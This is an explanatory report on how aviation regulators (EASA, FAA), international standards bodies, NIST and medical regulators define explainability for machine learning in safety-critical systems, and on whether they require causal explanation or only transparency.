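# Defining explainability for safety-critical machine learning: causal explanation or transparency?

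## Why do certifiers ask for explanations of machine learning?

Explainability is the ability of a machine learning system, or of the people who built it, to give others usable information about how the system produces its results. It matters most in safety-critical products such as aircraft, medical devices and cars, where a failure can injure or kill. In machine learning, developers collect examples and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match them, so developers do not write the rules that turn an input into an output. Authorities that approve safety-critical products have long judged the software in these products by records that tie each piece of it to a stated purpose. Nobody can draw up such records for a learned model in the usual way. Authorities have therefore begun to ask for explanations, though they differ on what an explanation must contain. The difficulty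 is clear in civil aviation, where software rules leave little room for code that no one can account for.

### How airborne software earns approval

In certification, an authority determines whether a product meets the safety rules. For aircraft, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The organisation seeking approval, usually a manufacturer, is called the applicant and must supply the evidence. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that the authorities recognise certain industry standards as acceptable instead of dictating exact practices. They then agree with each applicant on a "means of compliance", which is how the applicant will show that the product meets the rules.

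The more harm a failure could cause, the more evidence an applicant must provide. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask how each could fail, and grade the consequences. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a joint project by manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, describes the five assurance levels based on these grades, from A for catastrophic hazards to E for those with no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorous the development work must be.

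Durand and colleagues give an illustrative table for an aircraft that lands itself. An erroneous pitch angle (how far the nose points up or down) is catastrophic, so the function that supplies it falls under level A and may fail at most once in a billion approaches. An erroneous latitude is hazardous, which corresponds to level B and at most one failure in ten million approaches. Failing to detect the runway is "major", which corresponds to level C and at most one failure in ten thousand. In their design, the runway detector does not operate the controls, and conventional equipment monitors its output.

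Such figures apply to functions. Redman and colleagues point out that engineers calculate no failure rate for the software that carries out a function. Instead, they assume that development at the assigned level is rigorous enough to keep design errors from contributing to a hazard. At the most demanding level, testing could not replace that assumption, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Confidence in airborne software therefore rests largely on how people wrote and checked it.

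The standard for that work is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Suppose one requirement is that a system must warn the crew when the aircraft is below a set height with its landing gear still up. A programmer implements it in a few lines of code that compare the measured height with the limit and check the gear. Testers derive cases from the requirement, with heights just above and just below the limit and the gear in each position, and they keep the results. The applicant records the links between requirements, code, tests and results, so that a reader can check that every requirement has been implemented and tested and that every line of code traces back to a requirement that justifies it.

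Structural coverage analysis checks the same thing in a different way, using a tool to record which parts of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a part of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. According to Redman and colleagues, tracing and coverage together establish that the software performs only its intended functions, and performs all of them.

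Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) state in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that classical programming does not need explainability, because requirements and traceability already account for each line of code. On that view, certifiers ask for explanations of machine learning to replace the line-by-line account they used to have.

### What a neural network changes

Vidot and colleagues show why developers turn to machine learning with the example of a program that has to find the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose. No one can write down every way a runway may look in all weather and lighting, and with every camera defect. Developers instead collect images, perhaps millions of them, and hope that these capture what a written requirement cannot.

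The model that learns from the images is usually a neural network. A digital image is a grid of numbers, which record the brightness of its points, and these numbers are the network's inputs. The basic unit of the network, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products together with one further number called a bias, and in a common design puts out zero if the sum is negative:

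output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The last layer gives the answer, such as the positions of the runway's corners in the picture. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it because such models often have millions of weights.

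Developers set the weights by training the network on images in which people have already marked the runway. A cost function measures how far the network's answer is from the marked one, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes machine learning from ordinary software on the grounds that data, rather than instructions, determine its behaviour. After training, the developers fix the weights permanently, which produces a frozen model. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning limits its guidance to frozen models. Durand and colleagues give the reason that a model that kept learning in service would no longer be the one that was verified.

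A neural network with frozen weights gives the same answer for the same image each time, an engineer can print out every weight, and the program that does the multiplying and adding is ordinary code that DO-178C handles well enough. But no one can say what a given weight is for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, say traceability fails here because people cannot interpret the weights and so cannot link them to requirements. Nor do the weights follow from physics, as the constants in a conventional navigation filter do. Durand and colleagues observe that tracing a weight to a requirement would mean going through the training data, which would first have to be mapped to requirements.

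Coverage also fails, but in a different way. The gear warning's code has branches, and coverage measures which of them the tests reach. A neural network's code performs the same multiplications on every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that a single test case can give 100% coverage. Some neurons output zero on one image and not on another, but counting which ones respond would not solve the problem, because no requirement specifies which ones should, and the count would not show whether the network has any unintended function.

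Redman and colleagues think that training images cannot stand in for the missing requirements, at least with the methods of 2020. A set of images may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the conditions the system will meet. They illustrate the danger with a doubtful story (their source is titled "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend") about a network that the military trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It did well in tests and badly in the field, because the enemy tanks had all been photographed on overcast days and the friendly ones in sunshine. A runway detector could fail in the same way. If almost every training image shows a runway with its approach lights on, the detector may come to depend on the lights. It would then pass any test that uses images from the same collection, but miss an unlit runway.

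Both authorities have so far kept learned components out of the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. EASA's concept paper initially allows none at levels A or B. The FAA started with a level D case, a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who may ignore it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the international committee drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for airborne machine learning, planned to cover only levels C and D in the first release because it had not reached agreement on A and B. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still calls for significant advances in assurance and certification before such systems can safely be used in critical roles.

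### Explainability and its neighbours

Four terms recur in this debate. Explainability is the capability defined at the outset, and EASA also defines it as a capability. An explanation is one piece of the information, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model turns inputs into outputs. It is high for a formula with three terms and very low for a network with millions of weights. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, limits and operation, whether or not that information identifies causes, so a manufacturer can be entirely transparent about a model that nobody can interpret.

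The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of declared conditions under which a learned component is meant to work. For the runway detector, it would include weather, time of day, location and runway type. In EASA's version, the applicant also states the range of each condition, how often its values occur, and which conditions depend on one another. The ODD fills much of the role that written requirements have in conventional software, because developers use it to decide what images to collect and certifiers use it to decide what the tests should cover.

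Authors agree fairly well on what ODD means but poorly on the other terms. Vidot and colleagues use a loss of "transparency" to mean that a human cannot follow the path from input to prediction, which is a matter of interpretability. Redman and colleagues use "interpretability" for techniques that produce a rationale for a particular decision, which is an explanation. ISO/IEC (2025) lists explainability and interpretability separately in the title of its technical specification, whereas EASA (2026) treats "transparency and explainability" as a single theme in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. That theme covers information that people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. An applicant could supply most of that information without explaining why the system produced any particular output.

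### Causes, or openness to inspection

This looseness hides a real disagreement that never surfaced with conventional software. Anyone who reads the gear warning's code can learn what caused an alarm, because the code compares the aircraft's height with a limit, and the alarm would have stayed silent had the aircraft been higher. With a neural network, the applicant can hand over the weights, the training images and all the test results, and the reader may still be unable to tell what in one picture made the detector miss the runway. The disagreement is over whether an authority should then insist on the cause, meaning whatever would have changed the output had it been different, or whether it is enough that people can inspect the system and judge whether to rely on it.

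Vidot and colleagues count four parties in aviation who may need an explanation (the designer, the authority, the pilot and the investigator) and expect each to need a different one. A certifier has months to examine the runway detector, with no particular flight in mind, and wants to know how it behaves across the whole ODD, on wet concrete at dusk as well as on dry asphalt at noon, and whether it responds to the runway or to something that merely appeared alongside runways in the training images. A pilot on the approach has seconds. It helps the pilot to know that the detector has lost the runway, or that the haze is thicker than its ODD allows, but a chart of influential pixels would be a distraction. An investigator arrives after an accident and wants to know why the detector missed the runway on that particular approach, and whether it would have found it with the lights on. These are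 causal questions in the strictest sense, and answering them requires a recording of what the camera delivered.

EASA sorts the needs in much the same way. Its concept paper lists "causal relationships between the input and the output of the model" among the needs of developers, certifiers and investigators. For pilots and other end users, it lists the need to trust the system, anticipate what it will do, and understand its actions and decisions.

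As the approach lights example shows, a network can give right answers for a wrong reason, and tests that share the training data's flaw will not expose it. This is the main argument for requiring causal explanations, but it is unclear whether anyone can supply them. Redman and colleagues found in 2020 that the available techniques were mostly heuristic. They let a developer test a guess about the model, but did not yield firm rules about its behaviour.

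Durand and colleagues argue that certifiers should stop trying to explain how networks work internally. They say that there are too many network designs, changing too fast, for certifiers to examine the inside of each one, and that allowing only models people can interpret would reduce performance and therefore safety. Inspecting the inner layers may help a developer find faults, but they consider it "unnecessary for the certification argument", which should rest on how the whole system performs. Two of the three worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous flight, so they write from the applicant's perspective. Their argument is also easiest to accept for the case they chose, because flights and simulations can plausibly check a limit of one missed runway in ten thousand approaches. If the limit is one failure in a billion, measured performance alone can't support the claim, and the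 certifier must again ask how anyone knows that the network does only what its makers intended.

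## How does the European aviation regulator define explainability?

EASA's definition of explainability is broad enough to cover both causal explanation and transparency. It appears in Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, along with a set of objectives for applicants. The concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes the objectives as usable but not yet definitive guidance, meant to give applicants an early view of what it is likely to expect. EASA can still apply them to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the authority and the applicant settle a point that the existing rules leave open.

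### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition begins with a "capability to provide the human with" information but does not specify whose capability this is. In the same pages, EASA describes explainability as a property that any safety-related AI system should have, which suggests that the system must explain itself. Yet engineers on the ground could use analysis tools to produce much of what the objectives call for. A runway detector that gives the pilot only a confidence figure may therefore count as explainable, as long as its makers can tell a certifier more on request.

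The information must be "understandable, reliable, and relevant". Whether it is understandable or relevant depends on who receives it. A plot of which neurons respond to straight edges may be very informative to the engineer who trained the detector but useless to the pilot. Reliability is the only part of the definition that concerns truth. An explanation can be understandable and relevant but still wrong about the model. For example, it might attribute a detection to the runway's edges when the network responded to the approach lights. The definition provides no measure of reliability, which is a real gap because someone who cannot follow the network cannot easily tell that an explanation of it is false.

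EASA also asks for an "appropriate level of detail" and "appropriate timing". These phrases tie the standard to the recipient's task without setting a minimum. A pilot a few hundred feet above the ground may need only a single word on a display, while an investigator may need every frame from the camera and several months to study them.

The last phrase, "how an AI/ML application produces its results", specifies what the information is about. EASA wrote "how" rather than "why", and a "how" question has several kinds of true answer. One is that the detector multiplies the brightness values by its weights, layer after layer, and outputs the runway's corners. That is accurate, and it fails as an explanation only because nobody could use it. Other answers could describe the main steps, state how much each part of the picture contributed, or name a cause, for instance that the detector would have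 missed the runway if the approach lights had been off.

EASA's definition allows any of these kinds of explanation, provided the recipient can use it. Its guidance on explanations for end users presents two of them as alternatives. The applicant might give the logic behind the reasoning, for which EASA's example is a "causal relationship", or the steps and the weight of each factor. Any requirement for causal explanation would therefore have to come from elsewhere in the document. EASA adds that the definition may change as research develops.

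### Two kinds of explainability for four groups of people

According to EASA, four groups need explanations: the engineers and data scientists who build the system, the certifiers who approve it, the flight crew and air traffic controllers who work with it, and the maintenance staff and safety investigators who later study what it did.

The agency serves these four groups with two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for end users, the people who use the system at work. Development explainability, whose full name is now "development & post-ops" explainability, is for developers, certifiers and investigators. EASA groups these three together because they all want a very detailed view of the system's inner function, whereas end users want something suited to the operation. A person's group depends more on how they use the system than on their job title. A mechanic who examines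 an aircraft's AI after a flight belongs with the investigators, but a maintenance engineer who relies on an AI tool to plan inspections is an end user of that tool.

Issue 02 defines only two types of explainability, but *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), which describes a decision aid for controllers, attributes three to EASA, one each for developers, end users and the organisations that govern and maintain the system afterwards. There is a case for three, since a certifier needs to know how the runway detector behaves in general, while an investigator needs to know about its behaviour on one approach. EASA handles this with a separate distinction between explaining the model as a whole (item-level or global) and explaining a single output (output-level or local).

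EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have, and the operational explainability it expects for end users depends on the level. The table shows the scheme from Issue 02.

| Level | Who decides and acts | One of EASA's examples | What the end user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The human does both, with better information | A display of other aircraft nearby | Nothing beyond the existing rules for cockpit design |
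| 1B, assistance | The human does both, with advice | An assistant that proposes where to divert | Enough to decide whether to take the advice |
| 2A, cooperation | The system carries out assigned tasks, and the human can override it | Automatic configuration for an approach | Feedback on what the system has decided or done |
| 2B, collaboration | Human and system share a goal and plan together | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue about the plan |
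| 3A, advanced automation | The system does both, and the human steps in when needed | One person on the ground with several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B, advanced automation | The system does both, alone | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, since there is no end user |

A runway detector that only marks the runway on a screen would probably be Level 1A. If its output is used for an automatic landing that the pilot monitors and can abort, it would be Level 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a product that looks like Level 1B, an assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that appeared at EASA's AI conference in Cologne in September 2026. It helps crews organise information and compare options. The company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the software should make its reasoning traceable to the crew.

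Operational explainability matters more as the system gains authority, but it no longer applies at Level 3B, where there is nobody to inform during the flight. Engineers would then do all the explaining before or after the flight. EASA expects to need development explainability at every level from 1 to 3, and expects the required depth to vary mainly with how serious a failure could be.

### Where causes come in

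EASA's reference to causal relationships between input and output comes from an introductory table of motives, where it is listed among the needs of developers, certifiers and investigators. Other needs in the same column also tend to concern causes: finding and explaining errors in the model, exposing undesirable bias, and investigating accidents.

EASA does not, however, use the word "causal" in its nine objectives for development explainability, which it introduces as a framework for reaching "an adequate level of transparency on the ML model". The closest they come to mentioning causes is in the guidance on the second objective, which refers to strengthening the "input-output link".

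A link between input and output is not necessarily causal. Suppose engineers find that the runway detector succeeds on 99% of test images in which the approach lights are on and 80% of those in which they are off. This links the lights to the detector's success, but it does not show that the detector uses them, because the airports that switch their lights on may also be the ones with wide, freshly painted runways. To find out, the engineers would have to remove the lights from the same image and run the detector again. An applicant who stopped at the percentages could fairly claim to have strengthened the link between input and output without knowing the cause.

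The causal phrase in the table also covers only the model's input and output, so an applicant could satisfy it by altering pictures and recording the model's answers, without learning anything about the layers in between. Next to the table, however, EASA writes that developers and investigators want detailed transparency on the "inner function" of the system. These are separate demands, because engineers could know that the lights cause a detection without knowing how the network represents them.

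The table has less force than the objectives because it only gives motives, whereas an applicant has to meet the objectives. If EASA meant to require causal explanations, it should have said so in the objectives, which begin "The applicant should".

### What the nine objectives would take

Nine objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover development explainability. For some of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how it expects to accept that an applicant has met the objective.

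EXP-01 calls for a list of the people other than end users who will need explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The list itself is the evidence of compliance, and it is useful mostly because it shows the applicant's assumptions. For example, if the applicant has assumed that an accident investigator can read a plot of neuron activity, the authority can object before an accident happens.

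Under EXP-02, the applicant works out what each of those people needs from an explanation. Besides the input-output link, EASA expects the explanations to help detect any bias left in the model and support the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. To check for bias, the applicant could break down the detector's results by runway surface, region and time of day. Ruling out unintended behaviour, which is the purpose structural coverage serves for ordinary code, is much harder because it requires evidence that something is absent. A test can reveal that the detector depends on approach lights if somebody thinks of varying the lights, but nobody can think of every factor to vary.

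EXP-03 requires the applicant to identify and document explanation methods that satisfy the needs, for the model as a whole, for single outputs, or for both. EASA gives examples from a joint project with the company Daedalean, such as maps of the pixels that seem to matter most, and calls them illustrative. It does not say how to show that a method has satisfied a need. An applicant would have to devise a test, perhaps by training a network to depend on the approach lights and checking whether the method reveals this dependence. EASA regards the area as a subject of current research and expects to add objectives or means of compliance as good practice emerges.

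With EXP-04 the subject changes to confidence. The system must be able to indicate how confident it is in each output, on the basis of actual measurements or of a calculation of uncertainty. A network's raw score will not do just because it lies between 0 and 1. A common check is calibration, which compares the stated confidence with the actual rate of success:

P(output is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

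Of all the outputs to which the system gives confidence p, a fraction p should be correct. If the detector is 95% confident about each of 1,000 images, it should be right on about 950 of them. The applicant would show this for high, medium and low confidence, and for different conditions within the ODD, because a detector whose confidence is right on average can still be overconfident at dusk.

EXP-05 requires the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, both in range and in distribution. The system can check range on a single image, for example by testing whether visibility is above the declared minimum. Checking distribution requires data from many flights, because each approach may be within limits even if an airline in a rainy region meets wet runways far more often than the ODD allows for. The average from the tests would then no longer predict performance in service.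 To show that such a monitor works, the applicant would feed it data from inside and outside the ODD and count the missed and false alarms.

EXP-06 requires a similar check on whether outputs stay within the expected performance. In flight, nobody knows the true position of the runway's corners, so the monitor has to compare the detector's output with another source, such as satellite navigation or the previous frame. An applicant could deliberately insert wrong outputs and show that the monitor catches them. EXP-07 covers outputs whose confidence is too low. The evidence would be a threshold that withholds most of the bad outputs without withholding too many good ones. Here EASA says that the outputs of an AI system may not always be fully reliable, and that the confidence figure should form part of an explanation where people need it.

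The last two objectives deal with recording. EXP-08 adds the results of the three monitors to the list of data to be recorded. EXP-09 requires means to record and later retrieve the operational data "necessary to explain, post operations, the behaviour" of the system and its interactions with the end user. EASA intends these data for the airline's safety staff, the applicant's engineers, who look for drift away from the conditions assumed in the ODD, and official accident investigators. For the investigators, the data must be good enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, and an airborne system needs memory that survives a crash. Because a frozen model produces the same output for the same image, an applicant could demonstrate much of this by replaying a recorded approach through the detector and checking that the outputs match those recorded.

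Only EXP-03 requires a method that explains how the model arrives at an answer. EXP-01 and EXP-02 concern planning, and everything from EXP-04 onwards concerns confidence, monitoring or recording. A detector could warn the pilot that the haze is too thick, report a confidence of 60% and store every frame, and still not show what in the picture it responds to.

A certifier learns from EXP-04 to EXP-08 how far to rely on the detector and under what conditions, which is transparency about its limits and operation. These functions can still be argued to count as explainability. A pilot who sees the confidence drop can break off the approach, which most accounts of neurons would not make possible, and a recording of the image is the starting point for any later search for causes.

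### What EASA concedes about neural networks

EASA requires learning assurance to come before all nine objectives. This is the planned work of showing that a learned component meets its requirements and copes with new data. Without the confidence it gives, EASA writes, "AI explainability is impractical". The agency does not elaborate, but an example illustrates the point. Suppose a method highlights the grass beside the runway. If the detector is known to work throughout its ODD, the highlighting is a clue worth following. If nobody knows how well the detector works, the highlighting might just as well come from poor training images, wrong labels or a fault in the method.

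EASA then concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner design of complex models, particularly neural networks, transparent enough. Learning assurance follows a W-shaped process. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down one arm and verification coming up the other, and EASA adds a second V for the data and training. An applicant can follow this process well, with representative images, correct labels and good results on new images, and still end up with a network that is no easier to interpret.

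Explainability methods are supposed to make up for this shortfall, and EASA expects them to support learning assurance in return. The process is not entirely circular, because an explanation can reveal a problem that tests missed. For example, tests may show that the detector generally works, and an explanation may then reveal that it depends on approach lights, so the engineers collect pictures of unlit runways. This process depends on the explanation being right, and EASA itself describes the methods for producing explanations as the immature part of its scheme.

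EASA also provides for systems that cannot be explained sufficiently. One part of its framework, safety risk mitigation, accepts that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" and addresses the risk that remains. EASA also acknowledges that current technology may not be capable of what some of its objectives assume. These provisions would make little sense if EASA required a complete causal account for approval.

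### From the 2020 roadmap to draft rules

EASA published its first AI Roadmap in February 2020. The roadmap made explainability one of four "building blocks" of trustworthy AI and, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, established the three levels of AI that later documents refined. A draft of the first concept paper followed in 2021. At that stage, EASA defined explainability as a capability to provide "understandable and relevant information" on how an application "is coming to its results". By Issue 02, it also required the information to be reliable, sufficiently detailed and well timed. These additions make the definition more precise about what the recipient needs and, with "reliable", about the truth of the information. None of them mentions causes, and the word "how" has been in the definition since the draft.

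The division into development and operational explainability dates from the work on Issue 01, the guidance for Level 1 systems that EASA released in December 2021. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) then broadened the building blocks, and Issue 02 put the two kinds of explainability in separate blocks. Development explainability joined learning assurance in a block called AI assurance, while operational explainability became the first topic under human factors. Explainability therefore no longer has its own block, and an applicant would have to satisfy two bodies of guidance, one close to software engineering and the other close to cockpit design.

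Meanwhile the European Union passed its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 brings them into aviation indirectly, by amending Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules under that regulation for AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Section 2 requirements into account. This is weaker than applying them word for word, and leaves room to fit them to existing certification practice. EASA says the Act must be "applied coherently" with aviation's own safety rules and certification processes.

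Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, matches the agency's ethics objectives with the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Section 2 of the Act has no article titled "explainability", so any requirement for causal explanations would have to come from aviation regulation.

A European Parliament report shows that the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the AI Act, would also amend the aviation regulation. The Council of the EU gave the simplified rules final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

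EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the terms of reference for writing the aviation rules, a task numbered RMT.0742. EASA is to draft a general framework in response to Section 2 of the Act, write the accompanying means of compliance and guidance, and adapt the rules first for the parts of aviation that Article 108 covers and then for other parts, such as aerodromes. The terms also state that the work will build on Issue 02, so the 2024 definition has a good chance of shaping the rules.

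EASA published the general framework in draft on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to "detailed specifications" as well as means of compliance and guidance. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's aim of preparing for requirements on AI assistance (Level 1) and on teams of humans and AI (Level 2). Explainability remains among the key elements of the framework, which Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists alongside technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. The larger change is that explainability, previously a matter of advice to applicants, is on its way to becoming regulatory material.

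After that consultation closed, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent. A new Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision.

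The proposal appears to change little about explainability. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that goes through the opening chapters, reports that EASA has kept the division into operational and development explainability, with the same audiences for each. The post also reports a change that affects what explanations are for, which is that EASA now presents the operational design domain (ODD) as a "proxy" for traceability. A certifier of ordinary software can trace an output back to a rule, whereas a certifier of a learned system can establish that the output arose within the declared conditions. This does not identify what caused the output.

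The other development is "delegated oversight" at Level 3, in which an independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. The 2024 definition refers to providing information to "the human", so by that wording the information the detector passes to the overseeing system is not an explanation, even if that system depends on it.

EASA's most recent summary of its approach leans further towards transparency. Its September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific aviation authorities describes the combined theme of "transparency and explainability" without the phrase about how a system produces its results. The paper also suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants. Only one mentions explanations, and it is about the human role more broadly, including alerts, override and training. None is about what caused an output. A short conference paper is not a definition,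 and EASA may have left details out for brevity, but this is the advice it chose to give authorities that are only starting to deal with such systems.

The rules are unfinished. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Waller says this phase of the roadmap runs from 2024 to 2027.

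## What do the rules for medical devices, cars and high-risk AI ask for?

EASA's definition allows causal explanations but does not require them. Standards bodies, medical regulators and the European Union's lawmakers have their own versions of this requirement. Suppose a neural network reads chest X-rays and flags suspected collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray, so many of the training images marked "collapsed" also contain a tube. The network may learn to respond to the tube. It would then score well on images from the same hospitals but miss untreated patients, who most need to be flagged. This is the same problem as in the approach lights example. The texts can be compared by whether each would oblige the manufacturer to find out that the network relies on the tube.

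### Factors, reasons and causes in the international standards

In their joint vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors that influence its results in a way people can understand (ISO/IEC, 2022). A note to the definition adds that the aim is to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the result was the best one. This comes closer to asking for causes than EASA's "how". The tube influences the result, so an explanation that left it out would be poor. But the definition does not specify what counts as influence, and someone who had only seen that tubes and positive results tend to occur together might also say that the tube influences the result.

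ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability from September 2025, is more precise. It defines explainability as the property that lets a given audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour", and recognises two kinds of reason. A rationale is information on which the system based its decision, so it names causes of the decision. A justification is information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. If the network flags an X-ray because of the tube, "there is a tube" is the rationale. "The edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall" is a medically good justification, even if that edge had no effect on the network.

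An explanation under TS 6254 can express either. A manufacturer could therefore supply a true and medically sensible account of why the X-ray shows a collapsed lung, without mentioning the tube, and still meet the standard's definition of an explanation. A radiologist who read it would probably trust the network more, which would be a mistake.

TS 6254 also defines "cause", which few of these documents do. A cause is any circumstance that "can lead to a given decision", including the absence of a factor, the interaction of several factors, and steps in the decision process. An investigator usually wants to know whether the decision would have been different without the circumstance, but the definition does not require that it would have been.

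The specification includes a quality measure called behavioural accuracy, which is how well the decisions an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. This measure is useful, but it does not identify causes. If every collapsed lung in the test set has a tube beside it, the explanation "it looks at the edge of the lung" can predict the network's answers perfectly even if the network is detecting the tube.

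TS 6254 covers a wider range of audiences than EASA does, with separate clauses for ten kinds of stakeholder: users, developers, providers of products and services, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, the people about whom a system makes decisions, and authorities. Developers want to find and fix faults. Service providers may need to show that they comply with the law, and policy makers want to know what explanation methods can and cannot do. Users want reassurance that a decision is appropriate and will not harm anyone, and they may have to justify their own actions to others. The examples include a doctor who is thinking of overruling a diagnostic tool because its diagnosis is atypical, and a doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness.

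These needs can conflict, and ISO/IEC allow an explanation for an end user to favour comprehension over "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". Where several paths lead from the input to the output, the explanation may pick out the parts of the input that the user can control. This is sensible for a loan applicant, who can reduce their debts but not their age. It is risky for the doctor deciding whether to overrule the tool, because the omitted factor may be the one that shows the tool is wrong.

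TS 6254 excludes transparency from explainability and defines transparency as the communication of appropriate information about a system to the people concerned. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), classifies what a developer might disclose, such as intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses and performance measures.

### Accuracy about the system's process

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, is stricter about whether explanations are true. It accepts that some systems need no explanations. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) applies to systems that are intended or required to be explainable. These systems must give evidence or reasons for their outputs or processes, and the intended audience must be able to understand them. The explanation must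 correctly reflect "the reason for generating the output" or the system's process. The system must operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The fourth principle, which NIST calls knowledge limits, largely overlaps with EASA's objectives on monitoring and confidence. NIST's example is a classifier of bird species that is given a picture of an apple and returns the result that it found no bird. The third principle, explanation accuracy, is the distinctive one, and Phillips and colleagues separate it from decision accuracy. The X-ray network can be right about a patient even when the explanation misdescribes how the network produced its output, and the usual test scores would not reveal this error. A justification that left out the tube would satisfy TS 6254 but fail NIST's principle, at least if the manufacturer offered it as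 the reason for the output.

However, the principle has a loophole because it accepts an explanation that accurately reflects the system's process instead of the reason for one output. NIST's definition of "process" includes the design, the documentation and information about the training data, so a correct account of how engineers built the network and where they got the images would count as an accurate explanation. This report would call that account transparency, and someone could write it without knowing about the tube.

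NIST also lets accuracy vary with the purpose. Phillips and colleagues cite a tornado warning, which tells people to act without explaining why forecasters issued it. The warning might not score as highly accurate on some metrics, but its brevity suits people who have to find shelter.

Researchers mostly test an explanation's accuracy by changing something and watching the result. In one test that Phillips and colleagues describe, researchers gradually delete the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important and measure how far the network's score falls. If the explanation ranks the edge of the lung as most important and deleting that edge does not lower the score, the explanation was wrong. Deleting pixels is an intervention, so a principle that does not mention causes still depends on causal tests. Phillips and colleagues also cite research showing that an explanation may reproduce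 a model's predictions and still mislead people, which is a reason to doubt that behavioural accuracy is enough.

Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), in *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, told NIST that its draft had missed "capturing causal influence in local explanations", meaning explanations of single outputs. The final principles still refer to reasons and processes, not causes. The final report describes counterfactuals, which state how an input would have to differ for the system to decide otherwise, but only as one technique among many.

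Phillips and colleagues review research on how people explain their own judgements and conclude that these explanations are largely unreliable, although courts and hospitals rely on them every day. This finding can be used to object to asking so much of machines, but the review does not decide whether machines should have to do better. The comparison with people has limited force for safety-critical products, because a hospital can watch one radiologist's mistakes, whereas a manufacturer may sell the same network, with the same dependence on tubes, to a thousand hospitals.

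### Medical devices: logic "when available"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on a common vocabulary for medical devices. It appears in FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* and in MHRA's document of the same title, dated 13 June 2024. Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". Logic means information about how the device reached a result, or the basis for a decision. Explainability is how far anyone can put this logic into terms that people understand.

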